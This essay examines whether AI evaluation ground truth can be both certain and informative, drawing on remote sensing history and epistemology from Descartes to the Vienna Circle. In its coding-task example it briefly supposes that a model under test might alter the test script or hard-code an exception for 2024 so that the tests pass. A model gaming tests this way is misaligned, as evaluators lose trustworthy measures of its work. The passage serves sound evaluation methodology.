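# Can evaluation ground truth be both certain and informative?

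## What is ground truth, and what would make it certain or informative?

Evaluators usually test an AI system by giving it a set of questions or tasks and comparing its output with a record of the correct results, called the ground truth. If the task is to recognise animals in photographs, the ground truth is a list with one entry, called a label, for each photograph, such as "cat", "dog" or "horse". The system's accuracy is the share of photographs for which its answer matches the label, so a system that matches 920 labels out of 1,000 scores 92%. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with labels or some other rule for scoring, that different teams can use to compare their systems.

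In its technical sense, ground truth is the record that evaluators treat as correct, and it can be wrong. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the "value of the target variable for a particular item of labelled input data". The target variable is whatever the system should predict, such as the animal in a photograph. The standard notes that the term does not imply that the labelled data consistently match the real-world value. So if an annotator labelled a photograph of a fox "dog", the ground truth for that photograph is "dog".

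Researchers compare readouts as well as answers with such a record. A readout is a statement about a language model's internal state, for example that the model represents a certain sentence as false. Interpretability researchers derive readouts from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes with. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from the activations. To train a probe for truth, they need sentences already labelled true or false, and they need more of them to check it. A readout can also serve as the ground truth, for example when a researcher uses one to check what a model states about itself.

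### Where the term comes from

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, reports that the Oxford English Dictionary's first example of "ground truth", in the general sense of a fundamental truth, comes from a poem of 1833. The technical sense comes from remote sensing, the measurement of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, where anyone interpreting an image needed to know what was actually on the ground. Woodhouse could not settle who first used it this way, but his evidence points to military reconnaissance. He found the term in CIA papers from January and February 1964. A footnote in one defines it as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another lists requirements under that heading that include hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs of the target, airport logs and an analysis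 of all exposed materials in the area. The dictionary's first civilian example dates from 1965.

The term "ground truth" then spread to machine learning. *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information* (Joyce, 1978), published by NASA, covers collecting such data for a "supervised" computer classification of land cover in Landsat satellite data. In a supervised method, the program learns from examples that people have already sorted into categories. Labelled datasets are still used this way. Woodhouse (2021) counted 27,348 articles outside remote sensing that used the phrase, 22,302 of them in computer science and engineering.

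People in remote sensing objected to the term almost from the start. Williams (1972), in *Thermography*, called it simplistic and misleading and wanted it purged from the literature. He thought Carl Molineux of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories had defined it best, as "a philosophical hamburger". Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, gave more usable reasons. Collection errors had sometimes made "ground truth" false, and there were often so many variables that one wondered what the truth of the situation was. He preferred "surface observations". Woodhouse suggests thinking of an "accepted reference value", a phrase from measurement standards, or of the best available measurement. He would keep "ground truth" only for recording whether something belongs to a clear-cut category. For example, a person standing in a field can tell whether it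 grows wheat.

### A fact or a decision?

Researchers disagree about whether people discover ground truth or make it. According to *Discipline and Label* (2024), a social theory of data annotation, the ground truth in computer science does not exist independently of the minds of developers and annotators. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, similarly argue that every ground truth results from a series of decisions about sources, categories and labellers, any of which could have been different. In one of their examples, a team trained a model to sort Martian terrain into 14 types and got 74% accuracy. The team then assigned the same pixels to 5 coarser classes, trained a new classifier, and got 92%. Högberg and colleagues hold that neither set of labels is the right one until somebody specifies its purpose. Mission planners choosing a landing site, for example, might need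 all 14 types or only the 5 coarser classes.

Högberg and colleagues reject the view that such datasets are the best available representations of natural facts, arguing that other choices would have led to a different ground truth. That is true, but it weakens the view less than they suppose. Someone who hangs a thermometer in the kitchen could have hung it in the hall and got a different number, but the kitchen reading can still be right or wrong about the kitchen.

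Another of their examples is a much-used dataset that labels mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous". Its compiler derived the labels from a field guide and put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class. The dataset does not preserve which ones those were. Using two classes was a decision, as was the treatment of doubtful cases, but the compiler could not decide whether a given mushroom would harm someone who ate it. Some harmless mushrooms may therefore be labelled "poisonous", and those labels would be wrong about the mushrooms even though they follow the compiler's rule exactly. If ground truth were entirely a matter of decision, the labels would be correct by stipulation and would give a forager no information. It seems more accurate to say that people decide which question a label answers and by what procedure, but that whether the answer is right also depends on the world.

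### Three senses of "certain"

A claim is indubitable if it could never be reasonable to doubt it. Klein (1998), in *Certainty*, similarly defines a proposition as certain for a person who is fully warranted in believing it and has no legitimate grounds to doubt it. Klein notes that philosophers dispute whether any proposition meets this very high standard.

Infallibility is a different property, and it belongs to beliefs. A belief is infallible if holding it entails that it is true, meaning that nobody could hold it while it was false. "I exist" is the standard example, since nobody can believe it without existing. But infallibility does not show that a belief has good grounds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* points out. A mathematical theorem could not have been false, so anyone who believes it has an infallible belief,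 even someone who barely understands it and may have good reason to doubt it.

Some claims are certain in the practical sense that nobody doubts them. Descartes used the term "moral certainty" for certainty that suffices for ordinary life, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on certainty. Practical certainty may rest on good grounds or on none. In *Certainty*, Moon imagines a man who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous, and notes that he could be certain of this without good evidence. Most ground truth is certain only in the practical sense. In remote sensing, according to *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment* (2024), evaluators typically assume without comment that their reference data are perfect. The assumption rarely holds, and errors in the data can make a classifier's apparent accuracy differ greatly from its real accuracy.

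### Two senses of "informative"

The content of a claim is how much it rules out. "It will rain this week" has less content than "it will rain on Tuesday afternoon", because it rules out fewer possibilities. The relevance of a label is how much it helps answer the evaluation's question. A claim can have plenty of content and little relevance. For example, Hoffer mentions detailed measurements of the weather inside a crop canopy, which are unnecessary for identifying the crop species but could be essential for detecting disease with thermal sensors.

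Ground truth can be correct without being relevant, as in a case from Greenland that Woodhouse takes from work by Ryan and colleagues. Automatic weather stations on the ice measure albedo, the share of incoming sunlight that a surface reflects, with instruments whose uncertainty is below 5%. Scientists had used these readings as ground truth for satellite measurements, and when the two disagreed, people had tended to blame the satellite. But a station's instruments cover at most 346 square metres of ice, while one pixel of the satellite product covers about 214,000 square metres, some 600 times as much. Ryan and colleagues surveyed the surrounding ground with a drone and found that the stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%, because of topography and other variation outside the small patch they measure.

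A station's reading can be a correct label for its patch of ice and still be largely irrelevant to a climate model that needs the average over a large area. The satellite's value is relevant because it covers the right area, but it is sometimes wrong because the atmosphere between the ice and the sensor disturbs it. Evaluators of AI systems face the same choice. The property they want to measure is the target, and a proxy is something easier to record that they measure instead. In the ice example, the albedo of the pixel was the target and the albedo of the patch was the proxy.

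### Four claims about one coding task

Suppose that a calendar program crashes on 29 February and a user reports the bug. An evaluator gives a language model the program and the report. The model produces a changed version of the program, and a script runs a set of tests on it and writes the result to a log file. The scoring rule is that a task counts as solved if the tests pass, so the verdict in the log does the work of a label. The evaluator opens the log and might go on to make any of four claims:

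1. The log reads PASS.
2. The program passed these tests.
3. The program fixes the reported bug.
4. The model can repair software.

An evaluator who reports that the log reads PASS is unlikely to be wrong, but they might have misread the line or opened the log from yesterday's run.

The claim that the program passed these tests can be false even when the log reads PASS. The script might print PASS when it finds no tests to run. It might have tested an old copy of the program, or the model might have altered the script. Anyone who reads the log as a report of test results relies on assumptions about how the script works. Philosophers call an observation theory-laden when it depends in this way on concepts, expectations or assumptions that go beyond what the observer sees.

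Even if the tests did run and the program passed them, the reported bug may remain. The tests may not cover 29 February, or they may cover it only for 2024, and the new code may contain a special exception for that year. The person who wrote the tests may also have misunderstood the user's complaint.

The claim that the model can repair software covers many programs that nobody has tested. It could be false even if this program now works, because the published repair may have been in the model's training data, this bug may have been unusually easy, or the model may succeed only once in twenty attempts. People usually want to know whether the model is skilled at repairing software, and the test verdict is a proxy for that skill.

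Each claim in the list is about a different thing, so none follows from its neighbour without a further assumption. A program can fix the bug but fail a badly written test, and it can pass the tests while a fault causes the log to read FAIL.

### The argument

In the theory of knowledge, a basic belief is one whose justification does not depend on that of other beliefs. Foundationalists hold that every other justified belief rests in the end on basic ones, and Descartes wanted the basic ones to be indubitable. The difficulty with this plan applies to test logs as much as to philosophy. Call a claim substantive if it is about something beyond the record or experience that supports it. The argument then runs:

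1. A claim is beyond doubt only if it says no more than what is present to whoever makes it.
2. Such a claim does not entail any substantive claim.
3. So it can support a substantive claim only through a linking assumption.
4. The linking assumption can be doubted.
5. So certainty in the foundation does not reach the conclusion.

Step 1 is stricter than it may look. "The log reads PASS" is a claim about a file on a computer, and the evaluator could be mistaken about it. What is present to the evaluator is closer to "I seem to see the word PASS". Step 2 is then easy to accept, since a person could have that experience while misreading the screen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar problem for infallible beliefs. Uncontroversial examples about how things happen to be are hard to find, apart from a few beliefs that refer to themselves, such as the belief that one has beliefs.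 A foundation made only of infallible beliefs would arguably be "far too thin" to support much.

The same entry states the idea behind step 3 as a principle about inference. To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must be justified in believing the evidence and in believing that it makes the conclusion probable. The entry gives the example of someone who predicts that Fred will die soon because a line on his palm is short. Even if the predictor is right about the line, the prediction has no support without some reason to connect palm lines with length of life. For the coding task, one such reason would be that this script prints PASS only when the tests have run and the program has passed them. Step 4 is that scripts do not always behave this way.

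Some philosophers object that the second half of the principle confuses being justified with being able to show it. On their view, good evidence can justify a person's conclusion even if the person has no justified belief about the connection between the two. The person needs such a belief only to defend the claim to be justified. If they are right, step 3 should require only that the link holds, not that the evaluator has established that it does. This would make justification easier to achieve but would not obviously make anything more certain, because the evaluator could still reasonably wonder whether the link holds.

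The substantive claim can also be justified even if step 5 is correct. An evaluator who has run the script on fifty programs known to be broken, and seen FAIL every time, has a good reason to trust a PASS, and may have all the certainty that practice requires. Certainty in this argument means indubitability, and the conclusion is only that this does not pass from the evaluator's experience to the claim about the model. Resisting the argument would need either a claim that is beyond doubt and yet about more than present experience, or a linking assumption that nobody could reasonably doubt.

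## Can beliefs that cannot be doubted support knowledge of the world?

Descartes hoped to find claims beyond doubt and a safe way to reason from them to everything else people know. Few foundationalists today think he succeeded, and most no longer require the foundations to be certain. They still think there must be foundations of some kind, and their main reason has nothing to do with certainty.

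### The regress argument

In *The Raft and the Pyramid*, Sosa gives the example of someone who believes that driving tonight will be dangerous. She believes this because she expects the road to be icy. She expects ice because she thinks it will rain and then freeze, and she thinks that because she has heard the forecast and believes forecasts are reliable. Each of these beliefs seems to need a reason in turn.

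Van Cleve, in *Why Coherence Is not Enough*, sets out the problem as four propositions that together lead to an infinite regress:

1. Some beliefs are justified.
2. A belief is justified only if another belief serves as a reason for it.
3. A belief can serve as such a reason only if it is justified itself.
4. If one belief is a reason for a second, the second cannot also be a reason for the first, even indirectly.

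Sceptics avoid the regress by rejecting the first proposition. Foundationalists reject the second. A few philosophers reject the third and let chains of reasons end in assumptions that a person or a society simply adopts. Coherentists reject the fourth because they think beliefs can support one another. Infinitists accept all four propositions and the regress.

Foundationalists argue by elimination that there must be basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. An unjustified belief cannot justify another, a circle of reasons assumes what it should prove, and a finite mind cannot work through an infinite chain. The last point is open to question, because infinitists reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that people arguably have infinitely many justified beliefs, such as that 2 is greater than 1, that 3 is greater than 1, and so on. Even if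 the elimination works, it shows only that there are basic beliefs if there are any justified beliefs. James Pryor prefers to argue from examples, such as someone's belief that he has a headache, which does not seem to rely on any other belief.

The argument requires basic beliefs to be justified without help from other beliefs, but not to be certain. A foundationalist can hold that "there is a cat on my lap" is a basic belief and that it might be wrong.

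### Descartes's demand

Descartes (1641), in *First Meditation*, resolved to withhold assent from anything not fully certain as firmly as from anything plainly false. He looked for reasons to doubt the principles his opinions rested on, so he did not have to examine each opinion separately. His senses had sometimes deceived him, and he might be dreaming that he was sitting by the fire. Two plus three equals five whether he is awake or asleep, but an all-powerful God could have made him go wrong every time he added. Finally, he imagined an evil spirit devoted entirely to deceiving him.

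Only Descartes's belief that he existed survived, because the spirit could not trick him if he did not exist. So "I am, I exist" had to be true whenever he thought it. He then recovered some beliefs about his experience. He might not really have been seeing a light or feeling heat, but he seemed to be, and he thought this could not be false. These beliefs are only about what is present to the person who holds them.

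Descartes relied on God to get from beliefs he could not doubt back to his beliefs about the fire and the gown. In Sosa's summary of the reasoning, God exists and, being perfectly good, would not deceive us. If our common-sense beliefs were radically false, God would be deceiving us, so they cannot be radically false. Sosa adds that Descartes supported this argument with principles that could be doubted, and that later philosophers rejected his theory mainly for that reason. Hume began from similar standards and concluded that the claims of both science and common sense went far beyond what was justified.

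Descartes called his everyday opinions highly probable and said it was much more rational to believe them than to deny them. He felt free to treat them as false because he was, for the moment, interested only in knowledge, not in action.

### Infallible beliefs

The example of "I exist" suggests building knowledge on infallible beliefs. In Keith Lehrer's version of the definition, a person's belief that P is infallible if their believing P entails P, meaning there is no possible situation in which they believe P and P is false.

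Every belief in a necessary truth, such as the barely understood theorem, meets this definition, because a necessary truth is true in every possible situation. Someone could toss a coin to decide whether to believe that 7,919 is prime, which it is. If the coin lands in favour, their belief is infallible, but they have no reason for it and were equally ready to believe the opposite.

Contingent truths, which could have been false, cause the opposite difficulty. Few beliefs in them qualify, and those that do, such as "I exist" and "I have at least one belief", imply nothing about whether there is ice on the road, or even whether the person has a headache.

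A. J. Ayer argued in 1956 that the list could not be much longer. If a belief is wholly separate from the fact that would make it true, he reasoned, one can always suppose without contradiction that the belief occurs and the fact does not. A woman's belief that she has a headache is a different state from the headache, so it is at least logically possible for her to have the belief without the headache. "I have a belief" is an exception because the state that makes it true includes the belief itself. Ayer's argument has to be limited to contingent matters, since believing that 7,919 is prime is also separate from its being prime, yet the number could not fail to be prime. With that limit the argument seems right, and it applies to nearly everything people want to know, such as whether there is ice on the road, because the ice is separate from anyone's belief about it.

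Sosa concludes that Cartesian foundationalism is weak because there are fewer perfectly obvious truths than Descartes thought, and because those truths prove very little of what people ordinarily think they know. He points out that this is a reason to reject the Cartesian standard for knowledge only for someone who already holds that people know a great deal. Hume saw the same result but kept the standard, and so denied that people have most of this knowledge.

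Plantinga, in *Most of Our Beliefs Unjustified?*, gives a reason to doubt the standard itself. On the classical view, a basic belief must be self-evident, evident to the senses in a narrow sense, or one the person could not be wrong about. The person must see that these basic beliefs make any other belief they hold probable. Plantinga believes that he had cornflakes for breakfast and that the world is more than ten minutes old, but he knows of no basic beliefs of the approved kind that make either probable. He also knows of none that support the classical view, so he would break its rule by accepting it. He acknowledges that this does not show the view is false.

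### Direct acquaintance

Some philosophers have tried to repair the theory by looking for the guarantee in a person's grounds instead of in the belief. A woman is aware of her own headache in a way that she is not aware of ice on a road she hasn't seen. Bertrand Russell called this kind of awareness acquaintance. In passages quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*, he described it as direct awareness that involves no inference and no knowledge of truths. Acquaintance is a relation between a person and a thing, not a judgement, so it cannot be true or false. It requires the thing to exist, just as kicking a ball requires the ball to exist.

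Philosophers in this tradition use a test much like Descartes's to find out what people are acquainted with. They ask whether someone could be in exactly the same state if a given thing did not exist. Someone looking at a computer could be in the same state if the computer did not exist, because a vivid dream might be just like seeing one. So by this test, people are acquainted with their experiences but not with computers.

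Acquaintance with a fact is not enough to justify a belief about it. Someone looking at a ten-sided figure might believe that it has ten sides, but only as a lucky guess. Richard Fumerton therefore requires acquaintance with the fact, the thought, and the correspondence between them. The woman with the headache is directly aware of her pain, of her thought that she is in pain, and of the correspondence between the two.

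Laurence BonJour also requires the person to recognise that the thought fits the experience, but he seems to treat this recognition as a judgement. That judgement would need justification too, which threatens to restart the regress. Fumerton avoids this by saying that awareness of the fit is not a judgement, though Wilfrid Sellars and others have doubted that awareness without judgement can justify anything.

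Timothy McGrew proposes instead that a person can form the belief "I am experiencing this", where "this" refers directly to her current experience. The experience is then part of the belief, so she could not form the belief without it. This avoids Ayer's argument, because the belief and the fact are no longer entirely distinct. Sosa objects that such a belief has very little content, although "this" might refer to something as rich as the whole experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more serious problem is that the concept "this" lasts only as long as the experience. To compare today's pain with yesterday's, or to connect it with anything else she knows, the person needs a lasting concept such as "pain", which she can misapply.

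### The speckled hen

A woman glances once at a speckled hen in good light, and 48 speckles are in view. How many speckles appear in her visual experience, and does she know the number?

Gilbert Ryle suggested this puzzle to Ayer, and Chisholm's *The Problem of the Speckled Hen* (1942) discussed what it meant for theories of knowledge. Chisholm thought the difficulty was that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice", which is more serious than some speckles passing unnoticed. If the woman's experience shows exactly 48 speckles, she is presumably acquainted with a 48-speckled experience. But unless she counts, she does not know that there are 48, and even if she guesses correctly, her belief is not justified.

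Defenders of acquaintance have several answers. The viewer may be acquainted with her experience's having many speckles but not with its having 48, much as a person can notice that a car is dark without noticing the exact shade. Munton's *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen* draws on the study of vision to support something like this. It argues that people often see general properties without getting the more specific information, and that it is a mistake to think they see the general ones only by way of the specific ones. If so, the experience may not show any exact number of speckles. BonJour answers that she is conscious of all the detail but attends to only some of it. Another answer is that she may lack a concept of 48 speckles that she could compare directly with what she sees, although she might have one for three.

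Any of these answers would save the theory, but they all leave the woman with direct knowledge only that there are many speckles. To find out that there are 48, she has to count them, which takes time, relies on her memory of which ones she has already counted, and can go wrong. Most classical foundationalists do not allow basic beliefs about the past, even the very recent past, so they cannot treat the total as a basic belief.

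Many acquaintance theorists now accept that even basic beliefs can be false. A person might mistake a faint itch for a mild pain and still have some justification for thinking she was in pain. Fumerton has suggested that acquaintance with a very similar fact, in this case the itch, can justify the false belief. Critics find this puzzling, because the fact that her experience is merely an itch rules out its being a pain and so can hardly be evidence that it is one.

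### What an inference requires

Even someone with secure foundations has to reason from them to something else. The principle behind step 3 of the opening argument, known as the Principle of Inferential Justification, has two clauses. A person who infers P from E is justified in believing P only if:

1. she is justified in believing E, and
2. she is justified in believing that E makes P probable.

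The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example to support the claim that a belief can justify another only if it is itself justified. A man predicts that Fred will soon die because Fred has an untreatable cancer. When asked how he knows about the cancer, the man says it is just a hunch. His prediction is then unjustified, however deadly such a cancer would be.

The palm reader, who predicts Fred's death from the short line on his palm, illustrates the second clause. Even if short lines did go with short lives, his prediction would seem unjustified if he had no reason to believe that they do. Likewise, a man who knows that Fred has just swallowed hemlock seems unjustified in predicting his death if he has only a hunch that hemlock is poisonous, even though it is.

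Because of the second clause, the justification for P depends almost entirely on the assumption linking E to P. For example, E might be a driver's belief "I seem to see ice", and P "there is ice on the road". The first clause is easy to meet, because the driver can hardly doubt how things seem to her. To meet the second, she has to be justified in believing that experiences like hers make ice probable. She cannot deduce this, since she could seem to see ice when there is none. She also cannot learn it from past experience unless she already treats some experiences as evidence of how things were.

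If she infers the link from some further belief F, she needs to be justified in believing that F makes the link probable, and then needs support for that belief too. Without basic beliefs, the second clause would commit her to infinitely many infinite chains of reasoning. Foundationalists who accept the clause therefore need some beliefs about links to be basic. Fumerton thinks that people can be directly aware that one proposition makes another probable, in something like the way they can see that one proposition entails another. In 1926, Frank Ramsey objected to an earlier view of this kind, saying that we do not seem to perceive any such relations. Ali Hasan has argued that the objection is weak, but the idea that people can know such links without inference remains unpopular.

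Many philosophers, including some foundationalists, object, as already mentioned, that the second clause confuses being justified with being able to defend the claim to be justified. The hemlock case has some force against this objection, but a man who admits that his premise is a hunch has also given himself a reason to distrust it. A child who expects a walk when she sees her father put his boots on has probably never thought about what makes what probable, yet her expectation seems perfectly reasonable. A weaker version of the principle requires only that the connection appear to the person to hold.

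The dispute matters less for test results, because evaluators who publish a score have to show readers why it should be believed. That requires giving reasons for trusting the link, even if the evaluator's own belief was justified without them.

### Modest foundationalism

Modest foundationalists hold that basic beliefs can be fallible. Michael Huemer argues that if something seems true to a person, that gives her some justification for believing it, unless she has good reason to think it false or to distrust the appearance. Pryor defends a similar view of perception. A seeming differs from a belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines still seem unequal to people who know they are the same length.

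This gives people a much larger set of basic beliefs. "There is a cat on my lap" and "I had fish for dinner last night" can both be basic, and a person can be justified in believing them without first showing that her senses or memory are reliable. The second clause therefore has no counterpart at this level.

Huemer's principle may justify too many beliefs. In an example from Susanna Siegel, Jill is afraid that Jack is angry with her, and her fear makes him look angry to her when she sees him. If she does not know that her fear is affecting what she sees, the principle gives her some justification for believing that he is angry. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since her fear should not be able to produce evidence for itself. Huemer accepts the result. Other defenders say that Jill's belief is justified but that she can be criticized in some other way, or that her justification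 is not the kind needed for knowledge. These replies fit the idea that Jill has done nothing wrong from her own point of view, but they do not make the way Jack looks to her a more reliable sign of his mood.

William Alston adds a condition that would help here. He requires the person to have an experience, or some other mental state accessible to her, that is a reliable basis for the belief, but she does not have to know that it is reliable.

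### Reliabilism

In Alvin Goldman's early version of reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that yields mostly true beliefs and the person has no good reason to distrust it. Processes such as vision produce basic beliefs because they do not start from other beliefs. Processes that do start from other beliefs, such as reasoning, must yield mostly true conclusions when those starting beliefs are true.

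According to reliabilism, good eyesight can justify the driver's belief about the ice even if she has never considered how well her eyes work. Reliabilism also ties justification to truth, whereas Huemer's view allows that most of what seems true to a person might be false.

Lehrer objects with the case of Truetemp, a man who has had a chip implanted in his head without his knowledge. The chip gives him highly accurate beliefs about the temperature. He finds himself believing that it is exactly 47 degrees, though he has never checked such a belief against a thermometer. The process is reliable, but his belief does not seem justified. Giving him an odd itch whenever the chip is at work would not make it justified, so the case also counts against Alston's condition. Jack Lyons replies that basic beliefs must come from a perceptual system, which an implanted chip is not. Lyons may be right about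 people, but an evaluator who uses an accurate instrument that nobody has ever calibrated is in much the same position as Truetemp, and being told that the instrument happens to work does not help.

Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised a different objection in 1983. A person could have exactly your experiences and ways of reasoning, but have mostly false beliefs that come from a deceiving demon. She seems no less justified than you are, yet her beliefs are not reliable. Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification and said that she has only the weaker kind, meaning that she is not to blame for her beliefs. Critics answer that she is more than blameless because she reasons well, while someone who reasons terribly but cannot detect it may be blameless too.

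### Coherentism

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified because it belongs to a large set of beliefs that support one another. Sosa contrasts the foundationalist's pyramid with Otto Neurath's image of knowledge as a raft, which people must repair while afloat, standing on some parts to replace others. On this view, no belief has to be certain or even basic, and any belief can be revised.

Coherentists can also explain how weak sources become strong when they agree. Van Cleve discusses a formula of Huemer's for independent witnesses. Take two witnesses who glimpse the last digit of a number plate, each with a 30% chance of getting it right. They are both right 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). They are both wrong 49% of the time, but there are nine wrong digits, so if their errors are evenly spread they give the same wrong digit only about 5.4% of the time. When they agree, the chance that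 they are right is therefore 9 out of 14.4, or about 62%. In general, for n possible answers and witnesses who are each right with probability p, the chance that an agreed answer is correct is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)² / (n − 1)).

If each witness is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing a digit, the formula gives 10%, so their agreement adds nothing. Agreement can be evidence even when each witness is wrong more often than right, but only if each does better than chance.

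Van Cleve's main objection is that the coherence of a person's memories and experiences can't justify her belief that she has them, so she must have some other justification for that belief. Agreement among reports is evidence only if people really made the reports, so the agreement of witnesses in a novel is worthless as evidence.

Coherence also depends on generalisations about the world. Someone might seem to remember seeing and smelling a skunk last night, and now see the dustbin lying on its side. These fit together because of what she knows about skunks, which she knows partly from memory. If no memory provided any justification until it cohered with others, she could never have learned the generalisations that make them cohere. Van Cleve concludes that coherentists must either accept some basic justification or say, as a reliabilist might, that coherence can justify beliefs even if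 the person doesn't know that they cohere. The first option leads to a modest foundationalism in which coherence strengthens beliefs that already have some support.

### Easy knowledge

Modest foundationalism and reliabilism both let a person rely on a source before she has shown it to be reliable. Cohen argued in 2002 that this makes some knowledge too easy to get. A shopper who wants a red table sees one that looks red, and reasons as follows:

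1. This table is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights.
3. So it is not a white table under red lights.

If a table's looking red is enough to justify someone in believing that it is red, and it obviously follows that the table is not white and lit by red lights, then she seems to be justified in believing that too. But a white table under red lights would also look red, so the table's looking red is a strange reason to rule out that possibility. One could deny that justification always carries over from a belief to what obviously follows from it, as Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick did for knowledge and related notions. Most modest foundationalists are unwilling to deny this, because the principle seems so plausible in other cases.

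The second form of the problem concerns a track record. A cook puts a bag of flour on an untested kitchen scale, reads 500 grams and concludes that the flour weighs 500 grams. Because the reading matches that weight, she concludes that the scale was right. She does the same with sugar, rice and a dozen other things, gets a match every time, and concludes that the scale is reliable. If she was entitled to believe each reading to begin with, it is hard to say where she went wrong. A person could use the same reasoning to show that her own senses are reliable.

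Some philosophers, including Pryor, Peter Markie and Michael Bergmann, accept that this kind of reasoning can give justification to someone who doesn't doubt the source, although it would be useless against someone who does. This is hard to believe in the case of the cook's scale, because a scale that read 200 grams too heavy would also have passed her test, which compared every reading with itself. Fumerton thinks that classical foundationalists are less exposed to this problem, but that they make justification too hard to get.

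The cook would do better to put a one-kilogram weight on the scale, because the scale could then fail the test. She would need some reason, independent of that scale, to believe that the weight really was a kilogram. Similarly, an evaluator might check a test script by running it on fifty broken programs. Fifty FAILs count in the script's favour only if someone found out in another way that the programs were broken, for instance by running them and watching them crash.

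## Can an observation report be beyond doubt and still serve science?

When an evaluator tests a script on fifty broken programs, someone must have watched those programs crash, and everyone else has to rely on that person's report. All experimental science depends on such reports. If some of them were beyond doubt, they might provide the foundation Descartes was looking for, with much more to build on than "I exist".

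The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who wanted philosophy to be as open to testing as science, argued about observation reports between 1932 and 1934. They called these reports protocol sentences, because a protocol is the written record of an experiment. Rudolf Carnap had held that protocol sentences need no checking themselves and that scientists check everything else against them, but Neurath (1932) disagreed in *Protocol Sentences*.

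### Reports that can be struck out

According to Neurath, a complete report names the observer and includes a word for perceiving. In his example, Otto writes at 3:17 that at 3:16 he said to himself that at 3:15 there was a table in the room, which he perceived. "Now red circle" is incomplete because it leaves out who saw the circle.

The layers of Otto's report help a reader locate a mistake. Otto may have told himself that there was only a bird in the room and then written "table" to amuse himself. In that case he wrote the report but never said to himself what he wrote. Or he may have honestly said "table" to himself while hallucinating.

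Neurath then imagines a scholar called Kalon who can write with both hands at once. Kalon writes with his left hand that the room contained only a table at 3:16, and with his right hand that it contained only a bird. Scientists cannot accept both reports and may have to reject both, so reports need checking. Neurath sees no reason to treat a contradiction differently when finding it takes a long argument, for example when a report conflicts with a law and several other reports taken together.

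Neurath gave a person's own reports no special protection. He wrote that he might discard one of his own reports and adopt one from another observer, Kalon, instead. He asked the reader to imagine a man who has lost his memory and sight, learns to read again, and uses a special device to read his old notes. The man would read them as if someone else had written them.

So scientists have no stock of certain reports to start from. Neurath compared them to sailors who have to repair their ship while it is afloat, because they cannot bring it into dry dock and start again with better materials. The raft in Sosa's essay comes from this passage. Neurath applied the image to words as well as beliefs. Reports contain vague terms, such as "Otto" and "angry person", and scientists who make one term more precise may make another vaguer.

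Neurath also described a sorting machine for reports. It is built from the laws and reports that scientists already accept, and a bell rings when a new report contradicts them. The scientists must then replace the new report or rebuild the machine, but Neurath gave no rule for choosing between them.

### Is it a matter of choice?

Carnap (1932), in *On Protocol Sentences*, replied that he and Neurath had proposed two legitimate ways of setting up the language of science and had not made conflicting claims.

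He imagined someone finding a machine that displays numbered disks. It shows disks 1 and 4 when it is raining lightly, 1 and 5 when it is raining hard, and 2 and 4 when it is snowing lightly. From many observations, the finder works out a dictionary in which 1 means rain, 2 snow, 3 hail, 4 lightly and 5 hard. The finder can then read 3 and 5 as "it is hailing hard", even if the machine has never shown that pair.

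Suppose the machine shows 1 on a dry day. If the finder treats the numbers as signals outside the language of science, they are events and cannot be false, so the finder has to change the dictionary or some other belief. The finder could instead paint "it is raining" on disk 1 in place of the number. The machine then produces sentences, and the finder can reject one as false.

Carnap noticed that a dictionary can also be more or less cautious. Suppose a foreigner says "re" when it rains. A listener could translate this as "it is raining" or as "this man's body is in the state it is usually in when he observes rain". The second translation is more cautious and is right more often, because it is still true when the man mistakes another sound for rain. But listeners usually want to know about the weather, and with the cautious translation they have to infer it from the state of the man's body,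 which only makes rain probable.

Carnap came to prefer a version of the second method that Karl Popper, a philosopher in Vienna outside the Circle, had described to him in conversation. In this version, scientists may treat any statement about a particular place and time as a report and stop testing there. If they later doubt it, they can test it against other statements.

For example, a physicist might test the law T = 2π√(l/g), which gives the time T of a pendulum's swing from its length l and the strength of gravity g. With l = 245.3 cm and g = 981 cm/s², a swing should take 3.14 seconds. The physicist counts 20 swings in 63 seconds, between 5:37:04 and 5:38:07 on the clock, or 3.15 seconds a swing. The difference is small for such simple equipment, so the physicist takes the result as support for the law.

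Anyone who doubts the clock times can ask an observatory to check the clock, or a laboratory to measure how accurately this physicist reads the clock's second hand. Carnap even suggests having a physiologist confirm that the physicist was not feverish or under the influence of a narcotic. Each check produces more reports, and someone could doubt those too.

Carnap is right that scientists can choose which sentences to call reports. But the choice only determines whether they record an error in the dictionary or in the report, and does not make any claim about the weather more certain. The bare number 1 cannot be false because it has no meaning without the dictionary, and the dictionary is a linking assumption that can be wrong.

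### Why agreement is not enough

Schlick (1934), in *The Foundation of Knowledge*, agreed that every written report is a hypothesis. If a book states that N. N. made a certain observation, N. N. may have misdescribed it, by accident or on purpose, or the printer may have made a mistake. Strictly speaking, readers also assume that printed letters keep their shapes from one moment to the next. People's own records are no safer, since an experience they remember from two minutes ago may have been a hallucination or may never have happened.

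But Schlick, who led the Circle, thought his colleagues had given up too much. If scientists can revise every report, he argued, the only test of truth left is whether statements agree with one another. A fairy tale would then be as true as a chemistry textbook, provided it never contradicted itself. Its author could avoid conflict with accepted facts by setting the story on a distant star that nobody can observe, or could even leave it on earth and demand that everyone else change their statements to fit.

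Schlick argued that scientists who want to keep whichever statements let them change as little as possible must first decide which statements to include, because people also make statements as jokes or to deceive. To leave those out, scientists have to ask where each statement came from. In his view, people accept a fact of geography that many books report because they know how such reports come about, not because most books agree.

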